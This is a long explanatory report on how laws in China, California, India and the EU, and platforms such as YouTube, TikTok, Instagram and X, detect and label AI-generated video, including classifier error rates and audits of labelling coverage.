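China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require platforms themselves to label AI-generated videos. Toolmakers must record the content's origin in the file's metadata and, for services whose output could confuse the public, add a visible label. Platforms must check the metadata of each uploaded video. If a platform finds a record of AI generation, it labels the video as AI-generated. If there is no record but the uploader declares AI use, it labels the video as possibly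 AI-generated. If there is neither a record nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content.

In China, uploaders must declare AI-generated content, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. A toolmaker may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the toolmaker must keep a record for at least six months. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) described China in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* as the only country with nationwide rules that strictly require labels on every kind of AI content in public online spaces.

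California's rules rely on marks added by the companies that make AI generators. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, became law in 2024 and was due to apply from January 1, 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to August 2, 2026, and added duties for platforms. SB 942 covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool.

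From January 1, 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when this data indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, let users inspect the data, and not knowingly remove it. The law does not require platforms to run a classifier on videos without provenance data, so a clip that lost its metadata on another site could appear unlabelled on a platform that complies.

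India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificial audio or visual content that seems real and that people are likely to mistake for an actual person or event. Routine edits such as colour correction are exempt if they do not distort the content. Services that generate such material must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic, check the declaration by technical means, and label synthetic content. The government's 2025 draft would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules dropped this requirement.

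| Law | Toolmaker | Uploader | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and DSA) | Marks output, from August 2, 2026 | Discloses deepfakes if acting professionally | Assesses and reduces systemic risks, with labels as one option |
| China | Adds metadata and often a visible label, from September 1, 2025 | Declares AI content | Checks files and adds labels, from September 1, 2025 |
| California | Adds a hidden mark and offers a detector, from August 2, 2026 | No labelling duty | Reads and displays provenance data, from January 1, 2027 |
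| India | Labels output and adds metadata, from February 20, 2026 | Makes a declaration when a large platform asks | If large, obtains and checks declarations and adds labels, from February 20, 2026 |

### The EU's deepfake test

Under the AI Act, a video is a deepfake if it is AI-generated or manipulated, resembles something that exists, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission's July guidelines split this definition into four criteria, all of which a video must meet. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

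The resemblance must be close but need not be exact. The subject must be "existing", which the Commission takes to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. It must also be a realistic person, object, place, event or "entity", a term that covers animals and other living things.

Whether a clip would falsely appear authentic or truthful is the criterion that needs the most judgement. "Authentic" refers to how the content came about, and "truthful" to whether what it represents is correct. A clip can meet the criterion even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. The assessment depends on the whole context, including where the clip will appear and what its audience expects. The Commission considers the foreseeable audience rather than an average viewer. If a deployer can foresee that children or people with little experience of AI will see a clip, it may be enough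 that the clip would mislead them. But a deployer who shows a clip only to subscribers does not have to plan for one of them reposting it.

A photorealistic street scene invented by AI would usually be a deepfake. The Commission rejects a strict reading of "existing" places that would exclude invented streets, because plausible inventions can deceive people too. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite earlier work by Łabuz that also argued against limiting deepfakes to identifiable people and events. Photorealism alone is not enough, however. If the same street were the background for real actors in a feature film, it would probably not make the film a deepfake, because viewers do not expect a real location there.

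The Commission gives a dragon as an example of content outside the definition, since dragons do not exist in nature and a clip of one has no potential to mislead. Both reasons matter. If AI generates a photorealistic dragon above a burning neighbourhood, viewers will dismiss the dragon but may believe the fire is real. The guidelines do not settle this case, though they treat a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as harmless. For their own study, Rijsbosch and colleagues judged clips that mix realistic and fantastical elements by their dominant character. The AI tool's maker must mark the dragon clip either way, because the marking duty does not depend on realism.

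**A real clip with corrected colours** normally needs neither a mark nor a label. The Commission counts small adjustments to colour and contrast as standard editing, along with noise reduction and blurring faces. It also counts colourizing black-and-white video, so a museum would not have to disclose that it had colourized genuine archive film. The exemption does not cover edits that change the video's meaning, as extreme darkening or changing a person's skin colour can.

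**A real clip in which AI has replaced one object** may or may not need a label. Suppose someone films a demonstration and uses AI to replace a litter bin at the edge of the picture with a flowerpot. The edit doesn't change what viewers learn about the demonstration, and the Commission treats comparable background edits, such as removing a passer-by, as minor. If the same tool replaces a demonstrator's phone with a pistol, the clip shows an event that did not happen, so the toolmaker must mark the output and a professional user must disclose the change. News organizations have less room for background edits than advertisers do, because people look at news pictures to find out what happened.

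**A cartoon of a politician** is not among the Commission's examples, but two of them are similar. The Commission counts an AI-manipulated image that places a real politician in a clearly satirical scene as a deepfake, but not a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event, presumably because only the manipulated image could pass for a photograph. A cartoon has to resemble the politician to work, so it may well meet the first criterion, but few viewers would mistake it for a recording. If the cartoon speaks in a convincing clone of the politician's voice, however, listeners may believe that the politician said those words, and the audio could be a deepfake by itself.

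A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but the deployer may make it in a way that does not spoil the work. When a deepfake is both creative and informative, the ordinary disclosure rules apply. The lighter rule would not help the museum. If its bridge clip looked like archive film, it would probably be a deepfake even though its message was accurate, because the test covers video that falsely appears authentic *or* truthful. The Commission mentions inauthentic depictions of events in documentaries as likely deepfakes.

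### The platforms' own thresholds

Three of the four platforms have simpler tests, which turn mostly on whether a video looks real. Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the rules in force on August 8, 2026:

- Instagram requires a label on "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that has been digitally generated or altered".
- TikTok requires one on "AI-generated or significantly edited content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people".
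- YouTube requires disclosure when someone uses "AI to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content".
- X offers users a label but does not require them to use it. It does prohibit certain categories of synthetic and manipulated media.

TikTok also accepts a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of its own label. X's label seems to be new, since a UK parliamentary briefing in January 2026 found no specific labelling measures on X apart from Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts.

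Applied literally to the five cases, these rules give different results from the EU test:

| Case | EU: toolmaker marks it | EU: professional user discloses it | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic invented street | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic dragon | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Real clip, corrected colours | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
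| Real clip, one object replaced | If the meaning changes | If it could mislead | Yes | If the edit is significant | If the edit is meaningful |
| Cartoon of a politician | Yes | Usually not | Not for the picture | No | No |

On paper, Instagram's rule covers the most video because it sets no minimum for an alteration and applies to digital changes made without AI. The photorealistic dragon needs a label on both Instagram and YouTube because neither rule depends on whether the scene is possible. The companies may well interpret their rules more leniently. Still, an uploader can judge whether a clip looks photorealistic far more easily than whether it would mislead part of a foreseeable audience.

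The platforms' rules also apply to people whom the AI Act exempts. Article 50(4) doesn't require a teenager who posts an invented street scene for fun to label the clip, but TikTok does. In the EU, many of the labels that viewers see may therefore come from company policy, even where the Act has stricter penalties.

Many other platforms have no such rule. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms, including general networks such as Facebook, creative communities such as DeviantArt, knowledge-sharing sites such as Stack Overflow, and pornography sites. They collected 2,518 web pages between April and June 2025 and drew 431 relevant passages from them. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they governed AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general content rules.

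Gao and colleagues grouped the explicit policies into six themes: extending existing content rules to AI material, requiring or adding labels, setting restrictions specific to AI, limiting how users could earn money from AI material, building safeguards into platforms' own generators, and offering users educational resources and controls. Most platforms focused on enforcing existing rules and on disclosure. Ownership and payment came up less often, mainly on platforms for creative work or shared knowledge. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of the survey, 18 of the 40 platforms used labels, and disclosure requirements for users varied widely.

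The survey is a useful baseline but already dated, because it ended before China's measures took effect and more than a year before Article 50 applied. It also covered only platforms with an English-language service, and it examined companies' written policies rather than how they enforced them.

### Labelling by process or by harm

These rules reflect a choice about what a label should tell people. A process-based label states that AI made or altered a video, while a harm-based label warns that a video may mislead, however it was made. The museum's bridge clip would probably get only a process-based label, and the reposted flood footage only a harm-based one.

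Process-based labelling is practical because it depends on a file's history. A platform can often establish that history from Content Credentials or a watermark, even for millions of uploads, without deciding whether each video's message is true. The label also stays the same when someone reposts a clip, whereas a harm-based label would have to change with the caption. It is also easier for the platform to stay politically neutral, because it can apply the same rule to every party's videos.

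AI use has become a poor guide to what viewers need to know. Phones and editing programs use AI for subtitles, noise reduction and lighting, so labelling every video that used AI would soon put labels on a large share of genuine footage. Viewers might stop noticing the label, or take it to mean that the footage is fake. Honest creators could also lose engagement, which would give them a reason not to disclose AI use. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label.

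Supporters of harm-based labelling can argue that viewers care more about whether a video is misleading than about how it was made. A warning on misleading videos would leave out harmless AI-generated ones, such as a video of a dragon, and cover misleading ones made without AI. It would also appear less often than a label on all AI-generated videos, so viewers might pay more attention to it. But metadata cannot show whether a video is misleading, so someone has to decide, often before the facts are clear.

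Platforms have found such judgements difficult with other kinds of content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok. Of the videos researchers checked by hand, 37.3% carried a warning although their information was harmless, and 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no warning. These rates do not carry over to AI video, because the labels concerned health claims, but they show how often warnings can be misapplied. A mistaken warning also does more damage than a mistaken process label, because it casts doubt on the message and, by implication, on the person who posted it.

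The EU's deepfake rule combines process-based and harm-based labelling. Whether a professional user must disclose a clip depends partly on its potential to mislead, which is a harm-based condition, but the disclosure itself states only that AI generated or manipulated the content. The user therefore doesn't have to call the clip deceptive, and viewers don't see labels on videos of dragons or on colour correction. However, somebody must still judge context and audience case by case, and a toolmaker's watermark can't replace that judgement. China's rules are closer to pure process labelling. X's written policy is closer to the harm-based approach, since it bans certain manipulated media and leaves disclosure to the user.

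Sekwenz proposes a threshold between these two positions. She would base the decision on whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", not merely on whether someone used it. Her borderline cases include beauty filters, AI-written captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces. A caption that AI transcribes correctly leaves the video just as accurate a record, whereas a swapped face makes it show something that did not happen. A beauty filter is harder to classify because it may be trivial in a holiday video, but in an advertisement for skin cream it changes how the skin looks, which the viewer wants to judge.

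Sekwenz was writing about the March 2026 draft of the Code of Practice, before the Commission had finished its guidelines. The draft had an "AI generated" icon for content with no human contribution beyond prompting, and an "AI modified" icon for existing content that AI had partly altered. Two icons give viewers more information than one, but they don't settle how much modification requires a label. Under the final guidelines, the test is whether an edit changes the content's "meaning, style or intent", which is close to Sekwenz's answer. This works well for the litter bin and the pistol, but is less helpful for the beauty filter, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the meaning has changed.

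Sekwenz also warns that distinguishing generated from authentic video can have unfair results. Errors may affect some languages and forms of expression more than others, and politicians can dismiss genuine footage as AI-made. She argues that people therefore need an explanation of why a platform labelled their video and a way to contest the label.

Labelling is also only one way a platform can respond to a harmful video. The DSA requires platforms to file a statement whenever they restrict content, and Sekwenz examined about 153 million statements filed under "Synthetic Media" by late April 2026. Roughly 130 million reported removals and 19 million reported demotions, which show content to fewer people. Only 1.4 million, or less than 1%, reported labels. Facebook and Instagram filed almost 98% of the statements, so the figures mainly reflect Meta's reporting habits. They also do not show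 that Meta restricted the content because it was synthetic, and platforms may add many labels that these statements do not record.

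## Detecting AI video at upload and showing the label

A labelling rule has little effect unless the platform can identify which uploaded videos the rule covers. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that only a minority of the 40 platforms surveyed by Gao and colleagues described how they identify AI content.

### From upload to label

If the museum uploads its generated clip of the collapsing bridge, the platform can first check the file's metadata for a Content Credential or a plain source-type tag. Reading either takes little computation, so the platform can check every upload.

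The platform can then look for marks from its own tools. If the museum made the clip with a generator inside the app, the platform already knows where it came from. If the museum downloaded that clip, edited it elsewhere and uploaded it again, an invisible watermark can still show that the platform's own tool made it.

The upload form usually asks about AI use as well. If the museum's editing software dropped the metadata, its answer may be the only evidence left. But if the question is yes-or-no, the museum can't explain that ten seconds of a five-minute film are a reconstruction.

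If these checks don't establish whether the video is AI-generated, the platform can run a classifier on the frames and sound. The classifier returns a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. Real systems may run these checks in a different order or all at once.

The platform then chooses a label that fits the evidence and decides where to put it. It also re-encodes the clip, and either keeps the original signals in the new copy or discards them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip the signals after upload. When this happens, anyone who downloads the museum's clip and posts it elsewhere gives the next platform less evidence than the museum supplied.

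### YouTube's automatic labels

Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose AI use. In May 2026, it began adding labels automatically when a creator doesn't specify whether they used AI and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube says it bases these labels on "internal signals". The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* noted that the company did not specify the technical methods.

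Creators still have to disclose realistic AI content themselves. YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, directs them to the "AI use" setting, where they answer Yes or No. They must answer Yes if AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or generates a realistic scene that never occurred. The museum would have to answer Yes, as would a creator showing a fake tornado moving towards a real city. Creators don't have to disclose a dub in a clone of their own voice or an AI backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move.

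According to the same page, YouTube can label a video automatically because the creator used one of YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or YouTube's internal systems detected AI. Creators receive a notification and can usually remove a mistaken label by changing the answer to No. They cannot do this for videos that were made with YouTube's AI tools, contain C2PA metadata, or were labelled by YouTube after manual review.

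On YouTube's help page, the C2PA exception covers any content containing C2PA metadata, while in the May announcement it covers only videos whose metadata indicates they were "fully generative AI". The narrower version makes more sense, because C2PA metadata can also accompany camera footage or record a small AI repair.

Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk having the video removed or losing their place in the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money. YouTube says the label alone does not affect recommendations or earnings.

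### TikTok's three billion labels

TikTok identifies AI-generated video using creators' declarations, its own detection models, Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. It announced the watermark in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) as a backup for when metadata is lost. It planned to add the watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials.

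Only TikTok can read this watermark, so Instagram and X can't use it when someone posts the same video there. TikTok helps other platforms by writing Content Credentials into AI videos made on its service. In 2024, TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* described plans to keep these credentials attached when people downloaded a video or shared it elsewhere.

By November 2025, TikTok had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos. C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion "pieces of content" on July 27, 2026, when TikTok joined its steering committee. The trade publication ChannelX (2026) reported the figure as 3 billion videos. If the 2025 and 2026 totals count the same things, TikTok added about 1.7 billion labels in eight months, or roughly 7 million a day.

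These totals show that labelling has become routine on TikTok, but not how well it works. They combine labels from creators with labels from TikTok's systems, and they don't show how many AI videos went unlabelled or how many genuine ones TikTok labelled by mistake. A platform's count could double because its detection improved, because it wrongly labelled more camera footage, or because its users posted twice as much AI video.

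### Instagram's dependence on signals and disclosure

Instagram's usual label is "AI info". According to Meta's help page, its systems look for industry-standard signals that outside AI tools leave in a file. If the signal indicates that AI created the content, the label appears on the post or reel itself. If it indicates only that AI modified the content, viewers have to open a menu to find out. Content made with Meta's own AI tools may get a label automatically or carry a visible watermark.

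This distinction keeps conspicuous labels off photographs with small repairs, but it depends on how the file was made, not on what the edit changed. In the demonstration footage, AI turned a phone into a pistol. The metadata may record this as a modification, so the automatic system would leave the reel itself unlabelled, although it would visibly label the museum's fully generated bridge. Meta's rules still require the person who posts the pistol video to disclose the edit.

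Until recently, a video could get the label almost only if the user disclosed that it was AI-generated. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) reported that Meta could automatically apply "AI info" only to static images. Video and audio needed a declaration from the user or a referral to Meta's policy staff. This seems to have changed. Meta's help page now mentions reels when describing automatic labels, and in September Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four platforms applied labels automatically.

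The case before the Board concerned a Facebook post from June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran. A page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The post received over 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never prioritized it for human review. One of Meta's classifiers sent it to outside fact-checkers as possible misinformation, but they never rated it.

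Meta has two stronger labels for such cases, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". Both are for digitally created or altered media that pose a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter, and the second also requires reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them, after human review. When those teams looked at the Haifa video, they considered it too late for a label to be relevant. The Oversight Board decided that the post should have carried "High Risk AI", and pointed out that a page posing as a news outlet would not have exposed itself by declaring AI use.

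Meta therefore has one label based on how a post was made, which software can apply to millions of posts, and another based on potential harm, which a small staff applies by hand. The Board recommended clearer ways to send posts from the automated systems to the staff, so that Meta could use the high-risk labels much more often. It also wanted Meta to show users the Content Credentials themselves whenever they were available. According to a statement quoted by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, platforms sometimes read this data for internal purposes without displaying it.

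### What X discloses about its detection

X has published less about its method than the other three. Users can switch on a "Made with AI" label when they post, and X sometimes adds it automatically. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a small test of the automatic label. X labelled an image from ChatGPT but not images from Gemini or Grok, although ChatGPT and Gemini both attached C2PA metadata. The internal name of the notification that X shows to uploaders contains "C2PA".

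Roboin concluded from three still images that X probably uses C2PA metadata together with other criteria. This is weak evidence and doesn't show how X treats video, but it suggests that a readable credential does not guarantee a label. X can presumably recognize Grok's output most easily, since both belong to the same group of companies.

On March 3, 2026, X announced that creators in its revenue-sharing programme would lose their payments for 90 days if they posted AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated. Repeat offenders would lose their payments permanently. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* described this as the platform's first AI disclosure requirement.

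404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) quoted X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that X would find unlabeled AI war videos through Community Notes and through metadata "or other signals" from AI tools. Other users have to notice a fake before it gets a Community Note, so the note usually appears after people have watched the video.

X also has a broader ban on misleading synthetic media. Under its *Authenticity* (2025) policy, X may use its own technology or third-party reports to identify manipulated media, and may take no action if it can't reliably determine that the media is misleading.

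| Platform | Signals it reads in the file | Classifier | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | C2PA metadata | "Internal signals", method undisclosed | "AI" |
| TikTok | Content Credentials and its own watermark | Detection models | "AI-generated" |
| Instagram | Industry-standard AI signals | None described on its help page | "AI info" |
| X | Probably C2PA metadata, among others | Undisclosed | "Made with AI" |

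### Why one classifier label in six can be wrong

A classifier that is right about most videos can still label many genuine ones as AI-made. If a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 5% are AI-made, a classifier that catches 95% of the AI videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would label 95,000 genuine videos as AI-made.

There are 500,000 AI videos, so the classifier labels 475,000 correctly and misses 25,000. It also examines 9.5 million other videos and wrongly labels 95,000 of them. Of the 570,000 labels the platform adds, 95,000 are therefore wrong, or one in six.

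The error rate is so much higher than 1% because genuine videos greatly outnumber AI ones. If p is the share of uploads that are AI-made, r the share of AI videos the classifier catches, and f the share of other videos it wrongly flags, then

share of labels that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [rp + f(1 − p)]

The same classifier therefore gives very different results depending on what people upload:

| AI-made share of 10 million uploads | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
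|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 51% |
| 5% | 475,000 | 95,000 | 17% |
| 20% | 1,900,000 | 80,000 | 4% |

A platform can require a higher classifier score before it labels a video. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but reduces the share of AI videos caught to 80%. With 5% of uploads AI-made, only 9,500 labels are wrong, about one in 43. But the classifier misses 100,000 AI videos, four times as many as before.

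Camera footage does not acquire an AI company's signature by chance, so wrong labels from signed credentials, unlike those from a classifier, do not increase with the number of genuine uploads. A credential can still mislead if somebody signs a false statement or uses AI for a trivial edit, as the "erase" attack showed. But the platform can then inspect the record and find out who signed it, whereas a classifier's score gives an uploader little to examine or dispute.

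Using credentials first also makes the classifier's own labels less reliable. Suppose 300,000 of the 500,000 AI videos arrive with valid credentials and the platform labels those directly, leaving the classifier to find the other 200,000. If it is as accurate as before, it catches 190,000 of them and still wrongly flags 95,000 others, so one in three of its labels is wrong. Better marking by toolmakers would therefore slightly lower the error rate among all labels, from 16.7% to 16.2%, but double it among labels based on the classifier alone.

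This gives a platform good reason to let creators remove a classifier's label more easily than one based on a credential, and YouTube's rules broadly do so. But someone posting a fake can also answer No. YouTube can then review the video manually and make the label permanent, but its staff can review only a small share of uploads. X seems stricter. In Roboin's test, the user could not switch off the automatic label, even though other users had reported getting it on posts made without AI.

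### Wording and placement

A short label leaves viewers to guess how much AI was involved. The original label on Instagram, "Made with AI", caused trouble soon after Instagram introduced it in 2024. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that received the label after someone removed a speck of dust with an AI tool. AI had altered the file, but most people would understand "made with AI" to mean that a model had produced the picture.

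Meta's later wording, "AI info", avoids that mistake because it conveys almost nothing. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the explanation behind the label, which is hardly more definite: "Content in this post may have been modified with AI". That would understate AI's role in the museum's bridge clip, which contains no camera footage.

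Few viewers open a label to learn more. Meta counted over 1 trillion views of "AI info" labels on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024, and over 60 million actions such as clicking on one, or about 6 for every 100,000 views. The rate on Facebook was nearly the same. These figures cover all kinds of posts and count a view whenever the label loaded, whether or not anyone noticed it. Even so, a platform should assume that viewers will see only the words on the label.

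Viewers may not see a label if it is in the wrong place. When YouTube introduced its labels in 2024, it put most of them in the expanded description, with a more prominent version for topics such as health, news, elections and finance, according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. Since May 2026, the label for realistic content has appeared directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Adds Auto-Detection For AI-Generated Content* gives the label's text as "AI". Labels for cartoons and slightly altered videos are still in the expanded description.

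An overlaid label suits a feed where each video fills the screen and viewers swipe to the next without opening a description. But it covers part of the picture and competes with captions and buttons for space, which encourages very short wording. Placement can also vary between versions of the same service. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the research group AI Forensics found in 2025 that Instagram's website did not show the platform's AI labels.

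*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage et al., 2025), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, compared ten label designs, which differed in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. The researchers randomly assigned 911 participants to see social media content with one of these labels or with none. Participants who saw a label were more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. Their trust in the label depended on its design, so people may notice a label without trusting it.

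The labels made no significant difference to whether participants said they would like, comment on or share the content. Groups averaged about 83 people, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences between designs. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in their own feeds. Rijsbosch and colleagues list the study among those that found confusion about what AI labels mean.

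### Naming the source, and labelling accounts

Platforms can make a label easier to interpret by stating where the information came from. In 2025, TikTok added context on whether a label came from its own detection, the creator or TikTok's AI tools. An earlier version of its help page distinguished "AI-generated", which TikTok applied itself, from "Creator labeled as AI-generated".

A creator's declaration that a clip is AI-made is usually good evidence, because few people have a reason to disown real footage. A label based on detection is less reliable and, as in the classifier example, might be wrong one time in six. China's rules have separate labels for confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. YouTube uses a single format for all realistic AI content, which is easier to recognize at a glance but presents a classifier's estimate in the same way as a signed record.

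Instagram has also tested a label for whole accounts. Creators can choose to show a notice on their profile and beside their posts saying that the profile "posts content that was generated or modified with AI". This saves work for creators who post only AI video, and it covers clips that arrive without any signal. It is much less useful for the museum, which might post one generated clip and hundreds of genuine archive films, because the label would appear beside all of them without identifying the generated one.

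In November 2025 TikTok announced a test of a control that lets users choose to see more or less AI-generated content in their main feed. If the control uses the same detection as the labels, a photographer whose real footage TikTok mislabels as AI would also lose some viewers. In July 2026 the company was preparing to test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine, according to ChannelX.

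## Auditing whether platforms label AI video

Label coverage is the share of videos needing an AI label that have one. It can't be calculated from totals such as TikTok's three billion labels, which leave out unlabelled videos, so journalists and academics have run their own audits. In the most recent audit, from August and September 2026, 61% of test uploads were labelled, but only a third of the deepfakes in a sample of posts about risky topics were.

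### Two kinds of audit

In an upload test, the auditor generates clips with AI, checks which marks each file contains, posts the clips and looks for labels. A missing label is fairly easy to interpret because the auditor knows that AI made the clip and which readable signals it carried. If the museum's bridge clip reaches a platform with a valid Content Credential and stays unlabelled, the platform either did not read the credential or did not act on it.

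An upload test usually measures what a platform does with a file that still has the marks that identify it as AI-generated, when the uploader declares nothing. It can't show how much of the AI video in people's feeds has a label, because many honest creators would declare their AI use, and somebody planning to deceive viewers might remove the marks first.

In a feed sample, researchers collect posts that are already online through searches or recommendations, judge by eye which ones AI made, and count how many of those are labelled. The sample can include videos that creators declared as AI-made, reposts, and files that lost their metadata on the way to the platform. But the researchers have no confirmed record of which videos are AI-made, so any fake they mistake for real footage drops out of the calculation. When they find an unlabelled fake, they can't tell whether the platform ignored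 a signal that AI made it or never received one.

The search terms also affect the result. People who tag a video #aigenerated have already disclosed that it is AI-generated, so a sample built from such hashtags probably overstates how often platforms label videos from people who would rather not disclose this.

### Upload tests from 2025 and 2026

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora clip to eight platforms in October 2025, using the default settings. The file carried Content Credentials that identified OpenAI as the issuer and the clip as AI-generated. Only YouTube disclosed any of this to users, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers had to click to find them.

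TikTok and LinkedIn had publicly committed in 2024 to using Content Credentials to label AI video, so the missing labels fell short of that commitment. Meta and Pinterest had made that commitment only for images. A single clip can show that a system fails, but it can't show how often this happens.

Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

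Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post was labelled depended partly on the device used to upload it, so results from one device may not hold for others. Toolmakers were also partly at fault. Meta, for example, did not seem to attach Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai site.

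Indicator's headline figures combine images and video. Rijsbosch and colleagues reported results for each file, so the results for video can be separated from those for images. On September 21, 2026, they posted eight videos and nine images made with the ten AI tools described earlier. They used an empty account and standard settings, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. They posted only the videos to YouTube. Of the 59 uploads across all platforms, 36 got a label.

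| Platform | Videos labelled | Images labelled | All uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 6 of 8 | 8 of 9 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| TikTok | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 59% |
| X | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 41% |
| Total | 20 of 32 | 16 of 27 | 61% |

TikTok's overall score understates its performance on video, where it matched Instagram. X came last on video, and one or two clips alone don't explain its ranking. Across videos and images, Instagram labelled every file that X did, plus seven that X missed.

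The results for individual videos do not follow the strength of the evidence in the file:

| Tool | Machine-readable signal found | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials, SynthID | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok | Content Credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
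| OpenAI (Sora 2) | Content Credentials | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HappyHorse | Plain AI tag | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kling AI | Plain AI tag | No | Yes | No | No |
| Luma | None | No | No | No | Yes |

Five of the videos had Content Credentials, but the platforms still left 5 of their 20 uploads unlabelled. YouTube missed the signed clips from Grok and OpenAI but labelled the Luma clip, which had only a visible logo, probably because its internal detection system caught it. TikTok recognized two clips that had only a plain tag but missed the signed Sora clip.

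Viewers might not notice some of the labels recorded as "Yes" in this table. On three of Instagram's six labelled videos and one of YouTube's five, the label appears to have been only in the post's description.

Each cell records what happened to one clip from one account. The eight videos were not a random sample of AI video, and even if they had been, a score of 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true labelling rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The gap between Instagram's six labelled videos and YouTube's five therefore doesn't show that the platforms label at different rates. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded only AI-made files, so their test could not measure how often a platform labels camera footage by mistake.

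### Which signals survive a download

In the 2025 test, none of the eight platforms kept the Content Credentials on The Washington Post's clip or gave users access to them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked again in 2026 by downloading their own posts and examining them with the same tools as before. They could download Reels from Instagram and everything from TikTok, but only images from X, so they have no result for video on X. They retrieved the YouTube clips through the creator's account pages, and the copy an ordinary viewer gets might differ.

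Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. This fits the expectation that watermarks outlast metadata, but of the eight videos, only Gemini's had originally contained a SynthID watermark.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential. Some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. Files downloaded from the other platforms usually did not include the label. Instagram, for instance, recognized and labelled the Sora clip, but if someone had downloaded that Reel and posted it elsewhere, the new upload would probably have had no mark that the next platform could read.

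### Search results in 2025

Platforms look worse in feed samples than in upload tests. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The hashtags concerned ordinary subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump. Two people coded the material separately, without seeing its labels or hashtags. They disagreed on about 10% of a first batch and about 4% after that.

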